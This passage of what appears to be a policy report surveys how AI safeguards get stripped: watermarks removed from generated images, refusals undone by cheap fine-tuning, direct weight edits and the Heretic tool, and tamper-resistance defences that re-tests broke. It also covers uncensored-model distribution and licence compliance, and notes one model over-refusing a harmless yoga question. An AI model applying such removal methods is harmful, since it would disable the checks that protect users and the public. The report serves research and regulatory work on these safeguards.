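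A better objection to the assumption about small changes is that an attacker who needs to preserve one particular picture almost exactly may have few acceptable versions to choose from, and all of them might keep some of the watermark. This would matter to someone trying to pass off a well-known AI-generated image as a photograph, but less to someone who wants to fake a picture of a mayor taking a bribe, because many different pictures would serve the purpose.

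A developer could also give up the third assumption by making the detector more sensitive. The detector would then find weaker traces of a watermark, but it would also wrongly identify more real photographs as AI-generated.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the proof concerns a deliberate attacker willing to make many changes. It does not show that a watermark must fail when a platform compresses a picture or a user crops it. A law can therefore reasonably require a watermark to survive a list of common edits, but it probably cannot require one that nobody will ever remove.

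### Why open-weight generators are harder to watermark

The proof by Zhang and colleagues applies even when the attacker has no access to the generator's weights. Removing a watermark is usually easier for someone who has the weights. They can skip a separate watermarking program, and Bontcheva and colleagues warned that a watermark trained into the weights comes with its secret key.

A company that hosts its generator can keep the key secret and limit how often people query its detector. The first draft of the EU's Code asked signatories to set such limits, because an attacker can use a detector to check whether each attempt to remove a mark has worked. Someone with the weights and the key can run these checks on their own computer as often as they like, without the developer seeing.

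The draft also describes "amortisation attacks", in which someone does a difficult task once and reuses the result to make later attacks much easier. For an open-weight generator, that result could be a version of the model that no longer adds a watermark, which anyone could download. A built-in watermark would still appear in pictures from people who use the original version and don't want to remove the watermark.

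### Multiplying the losses

Persistence is the share of cases in which a safeguard is still present and working at a stated later point. Multiplying the shares of files that pass each stage gives an estimate of a mark's persistence. The calculation below estimates how often an AI-generated image or video ends up with a label that viewers can see without opening a description.

| Stage | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | Source of the figures |
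|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator adds a machine-readable mark | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | Audit: 15 of 17 files |
| The mark is still there when someone uploads the file | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Assumed |
| The platform labels a marked file | 87% | 67% | 47% | 57% | Calculated from the audit |
| The label is directly visible | 60% | 100% | 100% | 82% | Audit of public posts |
| **All four stages** | **37%** | **47%** | **33%** | **33%** | Product |

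The audited figures come from Rijsbosch and colleagues. The third row leaves out files from Luma, the one tool that added no machine-readable mark, because including them would count unmarked files as failures twice. The table has no separate stage for marks that survive the platform's own processing, because a platform can read a mark and add a label before deleting it.

Instagram labelled the largest share of marked files but falls behind TikTok because it places many labels only in the description. The results are rough because the visibility figures come from public posts rather than the test uploads, and the calculation treats the stages as independent. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that 80% of marks survive until upload. If only half did, TikTok's result would fall from 47% to 29%.

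The same method can be used to compare duties. TikTok's result would rise from 47% to 53% if every generator marked its output, and to 71% if TikTok instead labelled every marked file it received.

These figures cover only the first platform. When people download a picture and post it elsewhere, its metadata is usually already gone, so the next platform has to rely on the watermark. Assuming a watermark survives 90% of such reposts, about 59% of copies would still have it after five.

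## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and attempts to make them last

Fine-tuning can remove a chat model's refusals even if nobody intends it, much as a picture can lose its metadata when a platform compresses it. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to draft contracts, for example, may find that the model now answers requests it used to decline. Someone who sets out to remove the refusals can usually do so for very little money.

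Researchers have tried several ways to build safeguards that survive further training, but most failed when other researchers tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though it protects against fewer kinds of misuse.

### What refusal training changes

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge, including whatever the text contained about poisons or computer viruses. Developers then train it on far fewer examples to be helpful and to decline harmful requests.

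The later training changes how the model tends to respond far more than it changes the model's underlying abilities. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still contain the relevant chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities while rarely altering the abilities themselves. Removing this wrapper takes much less training than teaching the model chemistry would.

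Safety training can also affect only a small part of each answer. A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. An answer that opens with an apology naturally continues as a refusal, but if it opens in some other way, the training has much less influence on the rest.

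Refusal can be similarly concentrated inside the model. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found one direction in this space for each model that largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

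Later research suggests that a single direction is too simple an explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. The sets used different directions but shared a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after someone has suppressed the refusal. These findings have not made refusals harder to remove in practice.

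### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They tested it with 330 requests that broke Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies and had another model, GPT-4, grade how harmful the answers were. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and to about 80% after fifty.

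GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI screened customers' training data but did not flag these examples. The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before publishing.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on one collection raised the share of answers given the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may lose some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Mixing examples of refusals into the harmless data helped, but about a fifth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers still received the worst grade.

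In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a much larger model offered no better protection. They used LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning, on a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered one refused five (0.6%). The model's score on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 62% to 63%, so losing its refusals had not made it less capable.

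Arditi and colleagues made removal cheaper still by editing the weights directly instead of training the model further. They estimated that this cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, compared with 79.9% for the original. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The drop was at most 3.5 percentage points for the largest model in each family.

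The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 78% to 84% of the time for three Qwen models, but only 4% to 23% of the time for three Llama-2 models. Under different test conditions, the Llama-2 figures rose to between 61% and 80%. A regulator that saw only the first results might have concluded that Llama-2 had a durable safeguard.

### Tests on newer models

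Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, mainly from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, in *TamperBench*, the largest recent comparison. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while reducing its general ability by no more than a tenth.

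The limit on lost ability matters because damaging a model can make it look more dangerous than it is. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, some attacks made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its score on a harder version of MMLU from 59% to 18%. Such a model would agree to almost any request but give poor help.

Harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards here too, though less than deliberate attacks did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The law firm in the contract example would probably end up with a model that refuses less often but still refuses some requests.

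Most of the 21 models had no more than eight billion parameters. The researchers also ran a few attacks on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached scores of 0.88 and 0.93. The results don't directly measure the leading open-weight models of late 2026, which are newer and more capable. But nothing in the results suggests that larger models keep their refusals better.

### Training a model to withstand tampering

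A developer that cannot stop people from fine-tuning its model can try to make the fine-tuning less effective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this by simulating attacks during training. Their method, called TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the weights so that similar attacks will achieve less. It also tries to preserve the model's other abilities. In simplified form, the program looks for weights that minimise:

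*a* × (success of the simulated attacks) + *b* × (damage to other abilities)

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to set the balance between the two aims. A large *a* makes the model harder to misuse but also less useful. In the extreme case, a developer could prevent misuse by replacing all the weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues mostly used TAR to suppress knowledge rather than to strengthen refusals. They measured the suppression with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test weapons-related expertise without asking directly how to make a weapon. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, usually of 500 steps each. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

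| Subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so on average the attacks recovered little of the suppressed knowledge. An earlier method, RMU, reduced the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back up to 64.9%. TAR's main disadvantage was that it lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 percentage points.

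TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation quality score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How a small change to the test changed the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. TAR's developers then claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they lowered this to hundreds in a later version of their paper.

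The first problem was that fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results, for example because the program processes the examples in a different order. The re-test repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks on TAR five times each. For each attack, the best attempt raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. Their figures were within the re-test's range, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result. RepNoise also failed on some of the repeated attempts.

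The format of the questions also affected the result. The first published TAR model did no better than guessing in the usual test format, but it answered more than 45% correctly when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its normal chat format. The model had therefore kept some of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

TAR's developers released a second version that no longer had this weakness. But it often produced nonsense in reply to basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and the re-test found other side effects that the original tests had missed:

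| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

TAR's training may have caused the increase in harmful answers by overwriting some of the model's original refusals. A developer who protects a model against one kind of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, could thus make it more willing to assist with others.

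Newer defences have not done much better against determined attackers. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet attackers could still make those models produce harmful answers.

The defences looked more promising against a weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 training steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. A carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help when a downstream developer's data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone who can train for longer on more harmful data.

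Other researchers have bypassed these defences without harmful fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler, well-known methods to raise the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test for models that people run themselves.

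Another approach is to extend safety training beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model in stages. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe wording about three times as much in total as standard training did, and the effect remained strong well into the answer. This made the models more robust to attacks that bypass the opening words. Retraining of the weights is harder to resist, because an attacker can train the model on complete harmful answers.

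### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse protects people only as long as it keeps refusing. With data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents before pretraining so that the model never learns what they contain, and getting past its refusals doesn't reveal that content.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training data for terms associated with hazardous biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The stricter filter discarded all the rest. In a more lenient version, used for the last part of training, a second program read the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

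They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models' scores on questions related to biological threats stayed low. Models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much training.

Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A downstream developer who adapts a filtered model for another purpose is therefore unlikely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

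Filtering also seemed to remove little useful ability. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the strict filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect. A vaccine researcher might also want some of the knowledge the filter removes, since the same virology can be used for medicine or weapons.

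### Where data filtering fails

A model can use a dangerous fact that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies that fact in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about biological threats together with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the models did well. Many AI products can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the paper.

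The researchers point out that a person who can search for the information may gain little from a model that finds it for them. This is a fair reply when the source is easy to understand, but less reassuring when a reader has the right paper and cannot follow it, because language models are especially good at explaining technical text.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied information, so the two safeguards partly covered each other's weaknesses. But none of the researchers' models, including those with both safeguards, resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

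Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as racist insults or threatening letters, because a model can write them using ordinary language that no filter could sensibly remove. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, such as a laboratory technique, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

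They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

The models in these experiments were small and had not been trained as chatbots. A much more capable model might infer missing facts from the related science it retains, but the study could not test this.

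A developer has to filter training data before pretraining, so a company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot add this safeguard. If a law requires certain knowledge to be absent from open-weight models, only the original developer can realistically comply.

### What a regulator could measure

A law that required refusals to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as California requires of watermarks, would need a way to measure that difficulty. Qi and colleagues suggest using safe ratings as a model. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, but doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

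A regulator could rate AI safeguards in the same way. For the filtered biology models, it might report that the safeguard withstood four fine-tuning runs of 10,000 steps each on 305 million tokens of relevant text, with no measured loss of general ability. It would also have to report that the safeguard failed when testers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The rating could include the dollar cost of removing the safeguard. A forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates the computing cost by multiplying the cost of each fine-tuning step by the number of steps needed. It estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents per step. If the cost per step rose in proportion to a model's size, the same number of steps would cost about $20,000 for a model a hundred times larger. But nobody knows how the number of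 steps needed changes with size, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of this.

An attacker may also spend less on computing than on data. The WMDP benchmark and the biology texts used in these attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker who had to assemble such material alone might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. This expense favours data filtering, because an attacker must teach a filtered model something it doesn't know. Removing a refusal requires far less material, and ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

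A safeguard that withstands many steps of fine-tuning can sound stronger than it is. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run several thousand, so a safeguard that lasts ten times as long may be only slightly harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues recount a finding by Casper and colleagues that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. A regulator would therefore have good reason to require independent tests.

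Arditi and colleagues removed a model's refusals for less than $5, which proved that removal costs no more than that. A failed attack costing $200 shows only that this attack needs a larger budget. Another method might succeed for less, so a good rating is always more tentative than a bad one.

Testers also have to decide when to check the model. If they check only before and after fine-tuning, a model that loses its refusals almost immediately may look identical to one that loses them near the end. *TamperTest* proposes monitoring the model throughout fine-tuning and combining the results into a single score, the "tamper resistance integral". The score makes models easier to compare, but a regulator would still need to know which attacks it was based on.

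The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the altered model can do. If it cannot provide useful information about weapons, removing its refusals creates little danger, even if doing so costs only a few cents. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides a way to test open-weight models with and without their safeguards, and reports that public disclosures did not suggest that leading developers were doing such tests rigorously. The following month, OpenAI published a test of this kind, a simulated attack on gpt-oss-120b.

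Figures like these could also help a court decide what counts as a "significant technical modification" under the EU's new rule on sexual images. A modification that costs $5 and leaves the model's abilities intact looks less significant than one that costs $50,000, although the regulation does not mention cost.

A rating would also need a date and a named version of the model. The TAR results changed within months, after other researchers repeated the tests. If someone later finds an easier attack, the rating falls for every copy people have already downloaded.

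## What downstream developers and users do with optional safeguards

Removing a model's refusals or a picture's metadata is cheap and easy. But whether a law can leave a safeguard optional depends more on whether people actually decline it, remove it or forget about it than on how easily they could.

A safeguard can be missing for four different reasons:

| What happened | Example | What an outsider can observe |
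|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched it on | An app maker never runs the watermarking code supplied with an image model | Unmarked pictures |
| Someone switched it off | A customer pays to have a visible label taken off | That the choice exists, but rarely how many people make it |
| Someone lost it by accident | A hospital's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals | Differences between the answers of the original and altered models |
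| Someone removed it on purpose | A hobbyist strips out a model's refusals and publishes the result | The published model and its description |

A duty to turn safeguards on by default could help with app makers who never thought about watermarks, but it would do little about hobbyists.

### Marks on pictures from 50 image generators

The best field study of marking AI-generated images predates the European Union's marking duty by more than a year. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files for metadata and watermarks, and read the generators' documentation and any public code.

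They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), although five of these marked only some of their pictures. The results varied greatly with who had made the underlying model:

| Type of generator | Systems tested | Systems with machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| The app uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| The model or app runs on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
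| The app does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Eight of the ten systems from companies that used their own models marked pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models are popular with app makers, supply watermarking code with some of those models. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the matching detector on every picture and found no sign of the watermark in pictures from many systems built on these companies' models.

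This is probably the clearest evidence of a marking capability going unused, though the reason is unclear. An app maker may have left out the watermarking code, deleted it, or used a version of the model that came without it. The researchers may also have missed private watermarks they had no detector for. Some systems had no download button, so the researchers had to save the pictures in other ways, which may have removed metadata.

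The 38% figure is a share of systems, not pictures, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. Since the largest companies were the most likely to add marks, the share of all AI-generated pictures with a mark was probably higher.

Marking may also have improved since the study. When researchers tested ten popular AI tools in September 2026, 15 of 17 files had a machine-readable mark. But popular tools from large companies already did fairly well in 2025. No comparable recent test appears to cover the small apps that did badly.

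### Visible labels that users can switch off

Nine of the 50 generators put a visible label on their pictures, and five of those let users avoid it. Two let users choose in the app whether to include the label, and three left it off for paying customers.

A company that charges customers to remove its label has a reason to make the label conspicuous, but also a reason to want customers to remove it. The label is on by default in the free version, so the company might comply with a duty to label by default while earning money from everyone who opts out. The number of customers who pay for removal is not public. If heavy users are more likely to pay, the share of pictures without a label could be much larger than the share of customers who opt out.

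### Refusals that developers lose by accident

In experiments, fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that general instruction data usually had this effect and data for a specific task rarely did. A law firm that trains a model only to draft contracts may therefore be less likely to weaken its refusals than one that trains it to be a better general assistant.

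Evidence from published models is mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' rate of safety violations was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts, and the difference was consistent with chance. The UltraMedical models had fewer violations, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had more.

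A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model is safer or less safe than the general one. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect, and controlling a robotic attendant is an unusual use for a language model.

A larger sample would help only if it were well chosen. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small open-weight models, and tested 14 of them. The selection favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed the refusals. This suited the paper's purpose of testing a repair method, but the results can't show how many ordinary fine-tuned models have lost their refusals. Estimating that would require comparing a random sample of published models with their parents.

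### Models altered to refuse less

Deliberate removal is easier to study, because people who publish altered models often advertise them as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such descriptions and used an AI model to classify the results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers.

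*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about two million models on Hugging Face, and uncensored models and their copies make up less than 1% of that number. However, one good uncensored model can be enough for everyone who wants one.

Publishing uncensored models has become much easier. In November 2025 producers began using Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. The monthly number of new uncensored models then rose from about 89 to about 338. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

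Production of the compressed copies is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of them. One of the three takes requests from the public. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs argue that such removals do little to reduce supply, because other accounts and sites hold copies of the same models.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Growth in these applications began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with one command. Developers may therefore respond more to how easy a model is to install than to how many models exist.

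Some companies have safeguards removed for commercial reasons. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known hobbyist because it wanted to sell a model that doesn't refuse requests. Other people then published 73 copies of the uncensored version.

The main weakness of these figures is that nobody checked the AI model's classifications by hand. The model labelled nearly a third of the search results irrelevant. The search also missed private repositories and other hosting sites. The applications averaged about seven GitHub stars each, a rough sign of interest, which suggests that most had few users.

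An "uncensored" label is also an imperfect guide to a model's behaviour. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests. The modified ones complied with 74.1%, according to 10a Labs, so they still did not comply with about a quarter.

### What download counts can show

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported much larger numbers. They identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, by starting with a small set of known uncensored models and datasets and tracing how other models derived from them. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

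However, their definition includes models that never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, which its developer released without training it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

Four other base models, all from the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, are in the top ten. Together, the five account for about 28% of all downloads in the study. The average is also misleading because about 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads.

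Download counts are weak evidence of use. One person may download a model several times, an automated program may fetch it every day, and someone who downloads it once may share it with many others. Many people also have lawful reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

Lin and colleagues examined 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored AI services, by monitoring network traffic and reading settings pages and online discussions. They traced 52 of the sites to open-weight uncensored models. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. These findings are better evidence of use than a download count, though they cover only sites that advertised themselves and whose models the researchers could identify.

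Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models through Ollama. About 23,000 of these generated most of the activity. The scans confirm that many people run models outside the large companies' control, but these computers may be running the models as their developers released them, with refusals intact.

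### Image models made to depict real people

People also modify image models to depict particular individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 of these modified models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

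Most variants are small add-ons trained with LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning. According to Hawkins and colleagues, 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes can be enough to train one. The researchers labelled a separate sample of 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women.

These modifications teach the model to generate a particular person's face rather than removing its refusals. The original developer could hardly have prevented this by leaving that person out of the training data. The relevant safeguards are the filters on hosted generators and the rules of the sites that distribute the modified models.

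Of the two sites in the study, Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it depicts. Civitai banned sexualised depictions of real people, but mainly policed the example pictures on its site and did not clearly ban the models themselves. In the hand-labelled sample, 3.8% of Hugging Face models depicted real people, compared with 18.5% of Civitai models. The stricter rule may have lowered Hugging Face's share, but the sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected models from them in slightly different ways.

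Even Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 of these models in December 2024. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent. Civitai policed models of children more actively, blocking uploads and removing models each month, and the researchers found none designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. A site can evidently enforce a rule when it looks for violations, although some uploaders may have described their models less openly.

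The study can't show how many sexual images people made. The researchers generated none themselves for ethical reasons, and the hosting sites have no record of what happens on a user's computer, where a single downloaded variant could produce thousands of images or none.

### Licence terms between the model and the application

A developer who can't control a model after release can still attach conditions to its licence. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) ban uses such as discrimination and disinformation, and require anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same bans. California's 2024 law similarly required developers to write a duty into their contracts with licensees.

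*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found RAIL licences on 24.0% of the licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) put their share at 12.1% of models about a year later. The two figures may cover different sets of models, so they don't prove that use of the licences halved.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for applications whose code loads popular Hugging Face models and compared their licences with the models' licences. When the model had an AI-specific licence with restrictions on use, only 0.4% of the applications kept a licence of that kind. In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and applications, the application broke the model's licence terms, usually by replacing them with a licence that allows almost anything.

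The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found violations in only 3.2% and 1.1% of them. They argue that the older rules were written for ordinary software and overlook terms specific to AI, which is a reasonable explanation for much of the gap.

Another reason these cases may not be violations is that an application on GitHub often contains only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. Its developer may not have distributed the model, and so may never have had a duty to pass on the terms. The user's computer downloads the model from a page that still shows the original licence, though hardly anyone who installs an application this way will read it.

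A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), tested a condition that is much easier to meet. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly any use but require people to keep a short copyright notice. The study traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Even when a model came with all the required text, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice.

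Of these applications, 74.2% had a complete licence and copyright notice of their own, so their developers were not simply ignorant of licensing. The problem often starts earlier, with the models. About 96% of the permissively licensed models did not include the licence text in their files, so application developers had nothing to copy.

None of these studies measured whether people obeyed the restrictions on use. People may ignore a ban on disinformation that they have seen, or comply with one they never saw because they have no interest in spreading disinformation. Lin and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. They found 98 open-weight uncensored models behind commercial websites, and 25 of those had licences that forbade commercial use.

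### Optional controls in chatbots

There is little data on optional controls in AI products. To set up parental controls in ChatGPT, a parent invites their teenager, who must accept before the accounts are linked. A teenager can also send the invitation. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set quiet hours or turn off features such as image generation. There appear to be no public figures on how many families have linked accounts or used these settings.

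The teenagers who would benefit most from these controls may be among the least likely to have them, because setting them up requires an attentive parent and a cooperative child. OpenAI planned from the start to rely less on families opting in. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*, the company described linked accounts as a step towards a system that predicts a user's age and applies suitable settings automatically.

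An age prediction can also switch safeguards off. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that if OpenAI determines that a user is now an adult, it notifies the user and the parent, disables the parent's settings and unlinks the accounts. If OpenAI is wrong, a teenager could lose controls that both they and their parent had chosen.

Knowing how many people use the controls would not show how well they work. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 test in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenager's account. The institute found that some controls took effect late and that risky content could still appear on the account. OpenAI has since introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so these results may no longer apply.

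Even less is known about how business customers use adjustable content filters. Some hosts let customers loosen or disable parts of their filters, for instance so that a hospital's chatbot can discuss drug overdoses. The hosts know how many customers do this, but there seem to be no published figures on how many keep the default setting, how many loosen it, and why.

### The V-chip, a compulsory feature that few parents used

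American television provides a longer record of what happens when a law requires a feature but lets customers decide whether to use it. Since January 2000, every new television sold in the United States with a screen of at least 13 inches has had to include a V-chip, which parents can program to block shows with certain ratings. The law imposes a pure capability duty, because nobody has to turn the chip on.

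The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001), a health policy research organisation, found that 40% of American parents owned a television with a V-chip about a year and a half after the rule took full effect. Only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block programmes, though four in five parents in the same survey said they worried about sex and violence on television.

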